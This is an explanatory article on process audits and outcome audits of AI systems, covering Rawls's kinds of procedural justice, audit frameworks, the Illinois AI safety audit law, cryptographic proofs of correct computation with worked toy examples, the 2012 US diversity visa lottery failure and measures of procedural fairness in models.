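# Process audits and outcome audits of AI systems

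## What separates a process audit from an outcome audit?

An audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system uses evidence to judge whether the system, or the organisation behind it, meets a standard. Employers use AI systems to screen job applicants, and courts have used them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Lawmakers in New York City and the European Union have begun to require audits of some of these systems. A process audit checks whether people or machines followed a specified procedure. An outcome audit scores results against a standard that does not depend on the procedure. The two audits can reach different judgements, because a company can follow its procedure and still produce bad results, or produce acceptable results by a method that the law forbids.

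Most definitions of an audit mention both the evidence and the standard. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of compliance with predefined standards, regulations or ethical guidelines. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024), which takes financial auditing as its model, is stricter about the standard. It requires verifiable or observable conditions that allow an auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence the audit can obtain. "The company calculated selection rates for men and women" would meet this requirement, but "the system is fair" would not.

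Some researchers use the word "audit" more loosely. *AI auditing* (2024) defines it as any evaluation that is independent of the development process and serves accountability. That definition includes much valuable work by outsiders, but it leaves out the standard a system is audited against, which is where process audits and outcome audits differ.

A process audit uses the procedure itself as the standard. The auditor compares a record of what happened with a specification, such as a rule, a protocol or a written policy. An outcome audit needs a standard for a right or fair result that can be stated without referring to the procedure that produced it. For a guilty verdict, one such standard is "The defendant committed the crime", because it doesn't refer to a judge, jury or rule of evidence.

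*Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice* (Cangiotti and Loi, 2022) illustrates a fully mechanical procedure with a deliberately absurd court, which counts the characters in the two sides' written submissions and convicts the defendant if and only if the total is a prime number. If this court were audited, a process auditor could recount the characters in every case and confirm that the court always followed its rule. An outcome auditor would check the verdicts against who had committed the crimes, and any correct verdicts would be correct only by luck.

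The kind of evidence an auditor examines does not determine whether the audit is a process audit or an outcome audit. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion, and the auditor compares success rates by sex, race and ethnicity. *The argument for holistic AI audits*, a post on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), classifies this as an outcome audit. The post contrasts it with the "governance audits" that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires of very large online platforms and search engines, in which the auditor evaluates internal practices and risk frameworks.

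That sorting works less well when a company does its own testing. Lam and colleagues distinguish direct assessment, in which the auditor tests the system, from indirect verification, in which the company runs the tests and the auditor evaluates the company's procedures and documents. Their own criteria for Local Law 144 use indirect verification. An auditor who works this way has a table of success rates but mainly checks whether the company produced it properly, which is in substance a process audit of the company's outcome audit.

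### Rawls's three kinds of procedural justice

An outcome audit requires an independent standard for the right result. Whether such a standard exists is a question about justice, and the usual starting point is a short passage in *A Theory of Justice* by the political philosopher John Rawls (1999, first published in 1971). Rawls sorted procedures by whether there is such a standard and whether the procedure is sure to meet it.

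Rawls's example of perfect procedural justice is dividing a cake among several people, where the fair division is an equal one. One person cuts the cake and takes the last slice after the others have chosen, so the cutter gets the largest possible share by cutting equally. The standard of equal slices is independent of the procedure, and the procedure is sure to meet it if the cutter can cut evenly and wants as much cake as possible. He thought such cases were rare, if not impossible, when much of practical interest is at stake.

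Rawls's example of imperfect procedural justice is a criminal trial. The right verdict is "guilty" if and only if the defendant committed the offence, but no set of legal rules always leads to the right verdict. A court can follow the law carefully, conduct the proceedings fairly and still convict an innocent person.

Rawls used gambling as his example of pure procedural justice. If people voluntarily make a series of fair bets, meaning bets with zero expected gain, and nobody cheats, the final distribution of money is fair, or at least not unfair. Suppose four players start with $100 each. Fair bets could produce any division of the $400, including one in which a single player holds all of it, and there is no separate test for which division is right. Rawls considers the outcome fair "whatever it is, provided that the procedure has been properly followed".

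| Kind of procedural justice | Rawls's example | Is there an independent standard? | Is the procedure sure to meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Dividing a cake | Yes: equal slices | Yes |
| Imperfect | A criminal trial | Yes: conviction of the guilty and only the guilty | No |
| Pure | Fair gambling | No | There is nothing to meet; the result is fair if the players really made the fair bets |

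The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* illustrates the pure case with a coin toss that decides which team starts a game, and *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, uses a lottery. In each example the procedure must actually take place, as Rawls insisted. If it were enough that a fair procedure could have produced a distribution, almost any distribution would count as fair, since almost any could have resulted from fair gambles. A player who steals the other three players' money ends up with the same $400 as a player who wins it, but only the winner holds it fairly.

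People can disagree about which of the three kinds a procedure belongs to, depending on whether they have an independent standard for judging its outcome. Rawls wanted to treat the distribution of income and wealth as pure procedural justice, given just background institutions and, he added, at least so long as the outcome stays within a certain range. A utilitarian judges every distribution by the total satisfaction it produces, which is an independent standard, and so regards the same institutions as imperfect procedural justice. Two auditors of one AI system could disagree in the same way before either had looked at any data.

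A standard for correct outcomes can exist even when no one can apply it. Cangiotti and Loi argue that a person can be innocent, and deserve acquittal, because of facts that even the best human procedure would miss. A trial therefore remains a case of imperfect procedural justice even if an auditor cannot find out, perhaps ever, whether the verdict was correct. The gambling case differs because there is no hidden fact to find. Cangiotti and Loi also point out that all statistical models make errors in practice, so a model whose decisions have an independent standard is a case of imperfect procedural justice, like the trial, rather than perfect procedural justice, like the division of the cake.

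*Measuring the right thing* (2025), a paper on metrics for AI impact assessments, recommends keeping process and outcome separate while the debate over them continues, but raises the possibility that process does not need its own audit. On its reading of Rawls, we judge whether a procedure is just by thinking about its outcomes. If the outcomes a procedure usually leads to are all we need to know about it, a separate measure of procedural justice is superfluous.

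The argument has some force for cakes and trials. *Procedural justice* groups these together as "impure" cases, in which a procedure is just because its results are just. The argument fails for pure procedural justice, in which an outcome is just only because a just procedure produced it. Even for trials, the argument seems too hasty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, we can ask whether a procedure gives people an adequate opportunity to put their case, or forces them to reveal things they find humiliating, and those questions remain however accurate the verdicts are. Social psychologists have found that people often care more about whether an institution treats them fairly than about how they fare in the end.

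### Four meanings of "process"

In work on AI, "process" has at least four different meanings. If a tool scores job applicants and forwards those above an announced cutoff to a recruiter, an auditor of "the process" might examine any of the following.

One kind of process audit checks whether an announced rule was followed, for example whether a tool applied its cutoff to every applicant or somebody sometimes overrode it. The evidence is in logs and source code, so operators and researchers with access can perform this audit and ordinary users cannot. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) applies this approach to Lita, a companion AI agent with a memory, and compares the agent's descriptions of itself with users' judgements and with implementation records. Together, a user survey and a code audit can reveal a claim that users accepted although the mechanism behind it never ran.

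**The internal logic of a trained model.** The auditor looks inside the scoring model to check whether it treats a man and a woman with similar applications alike. This is the usual meaning in machine-learning research on fairness. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines procedural fairness as the absence of prejudice or preference in a model's internal decision process or logic, in contrast to distributive fairness, which concerns the resulting decisions. Nobody writes down in advance how a neural network should weigh each input, so under the definition above, this check is a process audit only if someone has specified that the model must treat like cases alike.

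Lawyers may find this usage odd. Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, call it "narrow and misguided". In law, they argue, procedural justice concerns the governance structures that guide human decisions, so an auditor should ask whether people can contest a decision and whether anyone exercised due diligence. They were criticizing an earlier approach that judged a model by the input features it used. Wang and colleagues also reject that approach, because a model trained on a sensitive feature such as race does not necessarily reason unfairly. But the legal objection also applies to the method Wang and colleagues propose instead, since it still examines the model and leaves out the institution around it.

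In the auditing literature, a process audit usually examines **the organisational procedures of a developer**, for example whether the vendor of the hiring tool documented its training data, tested the model before release and assigned someone to deal with complaints. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024) describes an audit of this kind at the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca, in which the auditors interviewed key decision-makers and reviewed a sample of documents. The study notes that an audit of procedures can verify a company's claims about its quality management, but not claims about the effects that a self-learning system may have over time. Much of what the EU AI Act requires is also procedural. According to Verma and colleagues, the independent bodies that assess certain high-risk systems check technical documentation and risk management procedures,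 though they often test the system too.

**An auditor can examine how a system's values were chosen.** Somebody decided what the hiring tool should look for in an applicant, and such choices matter much more for a general-purpose assistant. A developer might write the assistant's principles in-house, or it might convene a panel of citizens and adopt the text that wins a vote. In the second case, an auditor could examine how the developer picked the panel, whether it counted the votes correctly and whether it trained the assistant on the winning text. *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components* (2023) applies Rawls's pure procedural justice to the process that generates the data for a prediction or decision. It proposes separating out the objectionable parts of that process and making sure that the rest runs impartially. The paper is about data rather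 than the choice of values, but it also locates fairness in steps that come before the model's decisions.

A clean result in one of these senses implies very little about the others. An auditor may find from the log that the hiring tool applied its cutoff to everyone, even though the model that produced the scores penalises career breaks more heavily in women than in men. The vendor's files may still be in perfect order, and the vendor may have decided what makes a good applicant without consulting anybody. Auditors who say they audited the process therefore need to specify which process.

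### Alignment targets

Researchers use "alignment" for the task of getting an AI system to behave as it should. An alignment target is the standard for judging the system's behaviour, such as a user's instructions, a set of values or the result of a fair procedure. For a system that should follow instructions, a standard independent of the system's process is at least conceivable. If a user asks for a summary of a contract, for example, the summary's accuracy doesn't depend on how the system produced it.

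A purely procedural target follows the model of the gambling table. Suppose a fair procedure, such as a properly run public vote, settles how an assistant should handle requests on which people disagree. Under a purely procedural target, the settlement is right because the vote produced it, and any other settlement would have been right had the vote produced it instead. The appeal is that a developer would not first need to establish whose values are correct. Cangiotti and Loi observe that philosophers discuss pure procedural justice mostly where a prior definition of a just outcome is unavailable or disputed, and people often disagree about which values an AI system should have. Rawls saw a similar practical advantage in not having to keep track of the endless variety of people's circumstances.

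An outcome audit scores a system's results against a standard that is independent of the procedure that produced them. A purely procedural target has no such standard by definition, because any result counts as correct if everyone carried out the procedure properly. It is therefore unclear what an outcome audit of a system with such a target could score the results against.

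## How can an auditor establish that a procedure was followed?

Under pure procedural justice, a result is fair only if the procedure was actually carried out, so an auditor needs good evidence that it was. Auditors are rarely present when an organisation makes its decisions, so they usually rely on its records and what its staff can tell them. When software makes the decisions, an auditor can sometimes also rerun a decision or check a mathematical proof that the announced rule produced it.

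### Documents, logs and interviews

Most of what a company does when it builds and tests an AI system leaves records, including policies, test reports, minutes, sign-offs and computer logs. Lam and colleagues propose auditing such material with a "criterion audit". The auditor turns a law or standard into a public list of checkable criteria, and then works through five steps.

1. The auditor learns what the system does and how the company manages it, through a questionnaire or interviews.
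2. The company submits documents for each criterion. The auditor asks for more where they fall short, interviews employees or outsiders if necessary, and forms a provisional opinion.
3. The auditor checks that the documents are true, for example by examining official communication logs or by watching an employee repeat a calculation.
4. The auditor publishes a report that lists which criteria the company met and gives an overall opinion.
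5. The system receives a certificate stating whether it passed or failed.

Lam and colleagues wrote a set of these criteria for New York City's hiring law. Several concern disparate impact, which occurs when a practice disadvantages one group much more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. The company must make someone accountable for this risk, define that person's duties and provide evidence that the person carried them out. A job description can show that the duties exist, but the company needs other evidence, such as meeting minutes or testimony, to show that anyone performed them. The accountable person must also have influence over changes to the product.

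Other criteria require judgement. For example, a company has to decide whether a "positive outcome" of its hiring tool means an interview or a job offer, and this choice may change the success rates considerably. The auditor then has to decide whether the company's justification is reasonable. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that auditors currently learn to make such judgements mostly on the job.

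If the auditor neglects the third step, the audit certifies only that the paperwork exists. Lam and colleagues, who have carried out audits under the New York law, think the market pushes auditors towards such audits. Little prevents auditors from winning clients by making audits easy to pass, and companies can shop around for a favourable opinion. An auditor who imposes stricter independence rules than the law demands takes a business risk. Lam and colleagues warn that audits that only look rigorous encourage "audit-washing".

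### The Illinois audit requirement

An Illinois law will require the largest AI developers to undergo an audit of this general kind. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) in July 2026. California and New York already had similar laws, but Illinois was the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement takes effect in 2028 and applies to companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

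Section 10 of the statute requires each large developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how the developer manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover, for example, how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does to reduce the danger and how it protects the model from theft. The section also requires an annual audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", rather than a test of whether the models are safe. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority.

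The auditor conducts a process audit, checking whether the developer followed its own framework and met its other duties under Section 10. Suppose a framework states that the company will test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and will hold back any model that scores above 80. The auditor can check that the company ran the test, compared the score with 80 and obtained the necessary sign-off. The company can pass even if 80 is far too high, because the statute requires it to define thresholds but doesn't say where to set them. The audit can cover tests of results only indirectly, where a framework promises such tests and the auditor checks that they took place.

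Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) accurately calls this a "compliance audit", but describes the auditor as assessing compliance with the whole Act. The audit clause covers only Section 10. It therefore excludes the duty in Section 15 to report critical safety incidents to the state, which comes closest to a record of bad results.

The Act guards against some of the market pressures that worry Lam and colleagues. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor can see all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on its premises. These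 restrictions protect trade secrets, but they may also leave a later reviewer with little to check the auditor's conclusions against.

### From records to procedural regularity

Even a diligent auditor can end up with a record that doesn't match what happened. Many American jurisdictions, for example, require officials to certify voting software before anyone uses it. But *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) notes that in many cases updated, uncertified versions have replaced the certified ones because of pressure to add features or fix bugs. The certificate is then genuine but describes a different program from the one that counted the votes.

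Kroll and colleagues wanted evidence that would not depend on trusting whoever keeps the records. Their goal is procedural regularity, which means that an authority announces its rules and applies them consistently in every case. Publishing the source code is not enough, because a person who reads it can't tell whether the authority used that code in their own case. Publication can also do harm. Revealing exactly how the tax office selects returns to audit could help tax cheats avoid detection, and releasing the files of loan or visa applicants could expose private information. With machine learning, the source code may not contain the decision rule, since the system derives it from data.

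The proposal relies mainly on three tools. A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. An authority publishes a short string of digits computed from a file and keeps a secret key. Nobody can work out the file from the string, and the authority can't later produce a different file that matches it. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone convince others that a statement about a secret is true without revealing the secret. A seed is a small random number that a program uses to calculate all its other "random" numbers in a fixed way, so anyone with the seed and the inputs can rerun a lottery and get the same winners.

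An authority could combine them as follows.

1. Before it sees any applications, it publishes a commitment to its decision rule and a commitment to a random number of its own.
2. It collects the applications and publishes a commitment to them.
3. Someone outside its control supplies another random number, for example by rolling dice at a public ceremony. The two numbers together determine the seed.
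4. The authority runs the program and publishes a commitment to each decision, or the decision itself.
5. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed applications with that seed, gives those decisions.

If someone challenges a decision, a court can order the authority to open the commitments and can check that the contents match. Publishing the commitments early also makes it much harder for a corrupt tax office to write a rule that targets certain people based on what is in their returns, because the office would have to commit to the rule long before the returns arrived.

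### A lottery with six applicants

To see what each tool contributes, suppose a housing office has two flats and six applicants, numbered 1 to 6. The office announces that it will multiply each applicant's number by a seed, which is a whole number from 1 to 6, divide the result by 7, and give the flats to the applicants with remainders 1 and 2. Because 7 is prime, the six remainders are always the numbers 1 to 6 in some order, and each applicant wins with two of the six seeds. If all seeds are equally likely, each applicant has a one-in-three chance of getting a flat.

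To produce the seed, the office secretly picks a number from 1 to 6, say 3, and commits to it before applications open. After applications close, somebody rolls a die in public and gets a 4. The seed is the remainder when 3 × 4 = 12 is divided by 7, which is 5. If the die is fair, every seed is equally likely whatever number the office picked.

| Applicant | Number × seed | Remainder on division by 7 | Result |
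|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | No flat |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | No flat |
| 3 | 15 | 1 | Flat |
| 4 | 20 | 6 | No flat |
| 5 | 25 | 4 | No flat |
| 6 | 30 | 2 | Flat |

An auditor who has the office's number, the die roll and the list of applicants can recompute the table in a minute. But recomputing it would not be enough to catch a dishonest office. Suppose the office wants applicant 1 to win. Once the die shows 4, the office can write in its log that its secret number was 4 all along. The seed then becomes 2, because 4 × 4 = 16, and applicants 1 and 4 get the flats. The auditor would recompute everything from the log and find no mistake.

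The commitment is meant to prevent this. One simple method, called a Pedersen commitment, can be worked through by hand with small numbers. To commit to a number *m*, the office picks a random key *r* and publishes the remainder when 2<sup>*m*</sup> × 3<sup>*r*</sup> is divided by 23. With *m* = 3 and *r* = 5, the product is 8 × 243 = 1,944 and the remainder is 12, so the office publishes 12. An outsider learns nothing about *m* from this, because every other possible number also gives 12 with some key. For example, 4 gives 12 with the key 9. In this toy version, the office could find that key by trying all the possibilities and then claim to have chosen 4. Real systems use numbers so large that no known method would find a second key in a practical amount of time.

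Kroll and colleagues point out a remaining gap. An authority could publish a meaningless string as its "commitment" and later be unable, or refuse, to open it. Everyone would know that it had misbehaved, but not how. A zero-knowledge proof can show in advance that the office is able to open the commitment, and this too is possible by hand:

- The office picks two more random numbers, say 6 and 3, and sends the auditor the remainder of 2<sup>6</sup> × 3<sup>3</sup> = 1,728 on division by 23, which is 3.
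- The auditor replies with a random challenge from 0 to 10, say 2.
- The office calculates 6 + 2 × 3 = 12 and 3 + 2 × 5 = 13, and sends their remainders on division by 11, which are 1 and 2.
- The auditor calculates 2<sup>1</sup> × 3<sup>2</sup> = 18 and compares it with 3 × 12<sup>2</sup> = 432. On division by 23, 432 also leaves 18, so the proof is valid.

An office that cannot open its commitment can prepare a correct answer to at most one of the eleven challenges. With the much larger numbers used in practice, its chance of guessing which challenge the auditor will send is negligible. The auditor learns nothing about the secret 3 or the key 5, because the office's extra random numbers mask them.

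To prove that a whole program ran correctly, the prover turns each step of the calculation into equations between committed numbers and proves that all the equations hold. The housing office doesn't need this, since it can reveal its secret number and key after the draw, but it would if the applicants' identities had to stay private.

The office could still cheat if it could renumber the applicants after the die roll. It could swap applicants 1 and 3 and give the flat to its favourite without changing the seed. Kroll and colleagues call a related trick "shopping" for random values, and they propose fixing the order of decisions before anyone chooses the seed. Someone with access to the machine may also tamper with the randomness itself. An employee of the American Multi-State Lottery Association did this by installing software on the computer that ran the draw, then used its output to buy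 winning tickets.

### The US diversity visa lottery

Kroll and colleagues apply their method to a US State Department lottery that had recently gone wrong. Each year the lottery offers 50,000 permanent resident visas to people from countries that have recently sent few immigrants to the United States. A computer puts applicants in random order within groups based on where they were born. The department then works down each list until it has selected as many people as a legal formula allows, and checks whether they are eligible.

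The US State Department accepted applications for the 2012 Diversity Visa Program from October 5 to November 3, 2010. It posted the results the following May, then withdrew them because, according to its *Important Notice Regarding the 2012 Diversity Visa Program*, they "did not represent a fair, random selection of entrants, as required by U ...". According to the headline of IEEE Spectrum's *US Diversity Visa Lottery Programming Problem*, 22,000 people were unhappy about the glitch and 14.7 million were happy about it, since everyone who had missed out would get another chance.

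In *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process*, Geisel (2011), the department's deputy inspector general, traced the failure to November 2010, when the office responsible for the software stopped using a commercial statistics program that had worked for years and asked a contractor to write a replacement. The replacement had a coding error, so the order it produced wasn't random. By Geisel's account, 98 percent of the selections came from the first two days of the application period, and the program selected several members of the same families.

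The contractor had tested the program before the draw. According to managers and the contractor's staff, the tests checked that every region had the right limit and that the total number selected was correct. The faulty program could pass both tests because neither checked the order of the applicants. The contractor had also written the program and ran it. The department had an independent team for checking software, but nobody involved it. Nobody told the contractor that ran the old program about the new one until it was time for the draw.

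Geisel's review is an example of a process audit that relies on records and interviews. His inspectors compared the office's work with the department's own rules for developing software, and found that the office had not followed them. Geisel also cites the internal control standards of the US Government Accountability Office, which require thorough testing and approval of all new or revised software. The inspectors could explain the failure well, but only after it had happened. An inspection report in May 2011 had already criticised the same office for ignoring the department's standards.

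The department kept the original applications and ran the draw again. Some people who had lost their places sued, and a federal court dismissed the case on July 14, 2011. *Diversity Visa Lottery 2012 DV 2012 Results*, a copy of the announcement of the new results, reports that about 100,021 people were selected. The department selected about twice as many people as there were visas because many never complete their applications.

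Kroll and colleagues explain that publishing everything would not have made this lottery checkable. The program took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw and get the same result. Applicants also have a right to privacy. The department could protect it by publishing anonymous identification numbers instead of names, but it could then assign the winning numbers to its favourites after the draw.

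Under their redesign, the department would publish a commitment to the program in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, long before the draw. It would also commit to all the application data. The seed would combine a number the department had committed to with random numbers from a public ceremony or independent organisations, and perhaps from the applicants. After the draw, the department would publish a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program and applications produced the announced result. This would help winners as well as losers. Some people suspect that the United States uses the lottery to reward secret collaborators, so winners may face reprisals at home.

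The redesign's proof would not by itself have prevented the failure of 2011, because the department could have committed to the faulty program, run it exactly as written and published a valid proof. The redesign also allows an oversight body to read the committed program and check that it does what the statute requires. This check could have caught the error, and the commitment would have assured everyone that the department ran the program the overseers had read. But the check works only if the human reviewers look for the right thing, which the testers in 2011 did not.

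The proof also depends on the list of applications. An insider could add fake entries before the department commits to the list and, if one of them wins, give the place to someone the department chose. The proof would still be valid. Kroll and colleagues concede that it is hard to show a list contains no extra entries, and suggest borrowing methods from secure electronic voting.

### Proofs about large AI models

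A lottery program is short, but a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, may perform billions of calculations to produce each word. Its users have good reason to want a proof, because they receive only text and can't tell whether the company used the model it advertised or a cheaper one. A proof could show that a particular model the company has committed to produced a particular answer from a particular prompt and seed.

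Rerunning a language model may not reproduce its original output, as Solberg explains in *Sable* (2026). Language models normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and the rounding can vary with the hardware, the software and how many requests the computer handles at once. A tiny difference can change one word, which can then change every word after it. This is a problem even for an auditor who only wants to rerun the model from a logged seed. Solberg's solution is to replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, so that the same inputs always give the same answer.

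The table compares systems that prove something about a model's answers or training. The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the two rows on training come from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Solberg supplies the rest, including the figures for FlashProve, a competing system from the AI company Anthropic. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and tokens are the words or word fragments it reads and writes.

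| System | What it proves | Model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | The model's computation for one request | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds to prove, 2.4 seconds to check |
| Sable | A complete reply, including the random choice of words | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens; 19 seconds to check |
| FlashProve | By default, the model's top choice for the next token | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | About 111 tokens per second, in batches of 24 texts of 1,024 tokens |
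| Kaizen | One step of training | VGG-11, an image-recognition network | About 15 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on test data | Language models with up to 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the largest, counting only the operations in the benchmark |

These figures are not directly comparable, because the systems prove different things on different hardware. But they do suggest that proving individual answers has become practical for some purposes. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it, which is too slow to do for every conversation but feasible for a sample that an auditor picks.

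Other methods are less demanding. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so many computers can work at the same time, and its proofs take up only about 6.9 kilobytes per layer for fairly small models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* replaces a proof of the whole calculation with partial checks. The company commits to all the intermediate values, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals the values and weights along a path through the network. Checking them takes about 12 milliseconds. This gives an auditor less direct evidence, since each check covers only part of the calculation.

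Sable's proofs are exact only for its whole-number version of Qwen2.5, which picks the same most likely next token as the original at only 86.3 percent of positions. The other choices aren't necessarily wrong, but a company that tests the original for safety and then serves the whole-number version would have valid proofs about a model it had not tested. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that roughly 20,000 of them would reveal the weights of a secret model, so the system suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default it checks only one token, and it doesn't check the random choices models usually make when they write.

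Training is much harder to prove, because the proof has to cover every step and there may be hundreds of thousands of them. At Kaizen's 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove, and VGG-11 is tiny compared with a modern language model. Liang and colleagues conclude that proving the full training of a large language model is impractical with current techniques.

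They therefore prove the finished model's score on a test instead. The auditor and the developer agree on a measure, such as how well the model predicts a text or how often it refuses harmful requests. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the test data, so the developer can't tune the model to the test. The developer then proves the score without revealing the model's weights. This verifies an outcome audit of a secret model, but it provides no evidence about how the developer trained it. If a developer promised to train an assistant on principles that citizens had voted for, the auditor could not tell from the proof whether the developer had used the winning text.

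Proofs about answers have a similar gap, because each proof covers only what the company committed to. A company might add hidden instructions to the user's prompt or filter the model's answer before anyone sees it. Unless the company also commits to these steps, an auditor can verify every proof and still not know how the company produced the text on the user's screen.

### Bad rules that pass

All of these methods, from interviews to zero-knowledge proofs, check what happened against a rule. Kroll and colleagues state that procedural regularity does not make the rule a good one. The court that convicts defendants when the number of characters is prime could publish its rule, commit to every submission and prove every verdict. Similarly, an Illinois developer could set a reckless threshold and keep perfect records of applying it.

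The same tools can prove some facts about the rule itself, if someone can state them precisely. For example, a lender could prove that an applicant's credit score would have been the same if the applicant's recorded gender had been different. The program would calculate the score twice, changing only the recorded gender, and the proof would cover both calculations. This tells an auditor more than a proof of consistency, but someone still has to decide which property to check. A lender's model might pass this test and still penalise career breaks, which are more common among women. If the model is trained, the committed "rule" is also a file of perhaps billions of numbers, and a proof that the lender applied the same file to everyone doesn't explain how those numbers lead to a decision.

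## How do procedural fairness measures examine a model's decision process?

An auditor can't read a trained model's decision rule like a written policy, so researchers have tried to measure its fairness indirectly. They have surveyed people about the information a model uses, compared how much each piece counted for similar people from different groups, and drawn causal diagrams of how the data arose.

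A company could turn a measure of this kind into a specification. For example, it could announce that its hiring tool will use a set of inputs only if at least 70 percent of people accept every input in the set. An auditor could then check the tool against the announcement.

### Public approval of the inputs

*Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's process fairness as the fraction of people who consider each of its input features fair to use. A feature is a piece of information about a person, such as their age. The fraction excludes anyone who objects to even one feature.

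Suppose a hiring tool uses three features, and a company asks ten people about each.

| Feature | Who objects | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | Person 1 | 90% |
| Test score | Persons 2 and 3 | 80% |
| Length of career breaks | Persons 4, 5, 6 and 7 | 60% |

Every feature has majority support, but only persons 8, 9 and 10 accept all three, so the tool scores 0.3. If the company drops career breaks, the score rises to 0.7. The score also depends on how much the groups of objectors overlap. If persons 1, 2 and 3 had been among the four who object to career breaks, each feature's approval rate would be the same, but the full tool would score 0.6. An auditor therefore needs each person's answers, not just the average for each feature.

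People may change their minds when they learn what a feature does. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues therefore asked whether using each feature would be fair if it made the predictions more accurate, and whether it would be fair if it made one group more likely than another to receive a false prediction of high risk. They defined versions of the measure that use these answers. In the example, if career breaks improve accuracy and persons 4 and 5 would accept their use on that condition, the accuracy version of the score is 0.5. The researchers measured each feature's effects on accuracy and error rates from the data, because people tend to be bad at predicting these effects.

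They tried the measure on records from COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. 200 American workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk judged how fair it was to use each of nine features. The workers thought it fairest to use information closely related to the case, such as the current charge. They were less comfortable with a defendant's juvenile record, and least comfortable with features such as sex and race. The researchers left "fair" undefined because they wanted people's intuitions.

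Very conservative workers rated the features as fairer than very liberal workers did, and the liberal workers' ratings fell much more when a feature increased disparity between groups. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues don't claim that Mechanical Turk workers are the right people to ask. A company that wanted a high score could choose sympathetic respondents, so an auditor would have to check how the company chose them as well as how it counted their answers.

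Adding a feature can never raise the measure's score, because it can only increase the number of people who object. A model with no features therefore gets a perfect 1. When the researchers looked for the most accurate COMPAS model with no unfairness, they got this empty model. Accuracy improved sharply when they allowed the model to use the number of prior offences, and again when they relaxed the limit on unfairness enough to include age, which was informative but unpopular.

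The more serious problem is that the score doesn't depend on what the model does with its inputs. A hiring tool that subtracts a point for a career break would get the same score as a tool that rejects everyone who has had a break. Regulators can make a similar mistake. Xiang and Raji describe a rule proposed in 2019 by the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, which would have protected housing algorithms from some discrimination claims if they used neither protected characteristics nor close proxies for them. They point out that whether an algorithm uses these variables doesn't establish whether there is a causal connection between the algorithm and a disparity.

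### Comparing matched people

Wang and colleagues instead compare how a model treats similar people from two groups. Their measure is called group procedural fairness based on feature attribution explanations (GPF<sub>FAE</sub>). A feature attribution estimates how much one feature raised or lowered a particular prediction. Wang and colleagues mostly calculate attributions with SHAP, a popular method that varies a model's inputs and observes how its output changes. SHAP works on any model, and auditors don't need access to the model's internal numbers to use it.

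Here are invented attributions for two applicants with the same experience, test score and career break. A person's SHAP attributions add up to the difference between the model's score for that person and its average score.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Eight years' experience | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Test score of 75 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| One-year career break | −0.25 | −0.05 |
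| Sex | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| **Final score** | **0.50** | **0.80** |

If the tool forwards everyone who scores above 0.45 to a recruiter, Anna and Ben both get through. But their attributions differ, with the same career break lowering Anna's score five times as much as Ben's. Wang and colleagues want to detect this kind of difference.

One pair could be a fluke, so the measure uses 100 pairs:

1. The program picks 50 women at random and finds the most similar man for each of them.
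2. It picks 50 men at random and finds the most similar woman for each of them.
3. It calculates SHAP attributions for everyone in the 100 pairs.
4. It measures how much the women's attributions differ, as a set, from the men's.
5. It calculates how often a difference at least that large would arise if it shuffled the labels "woman" and "man" at random.

"Most similar" in the first two steps means the smallest Euclidean distance. The program puts all features on a common scale, squares the difference between two people on each feature, adds up the squares and takes the square root.

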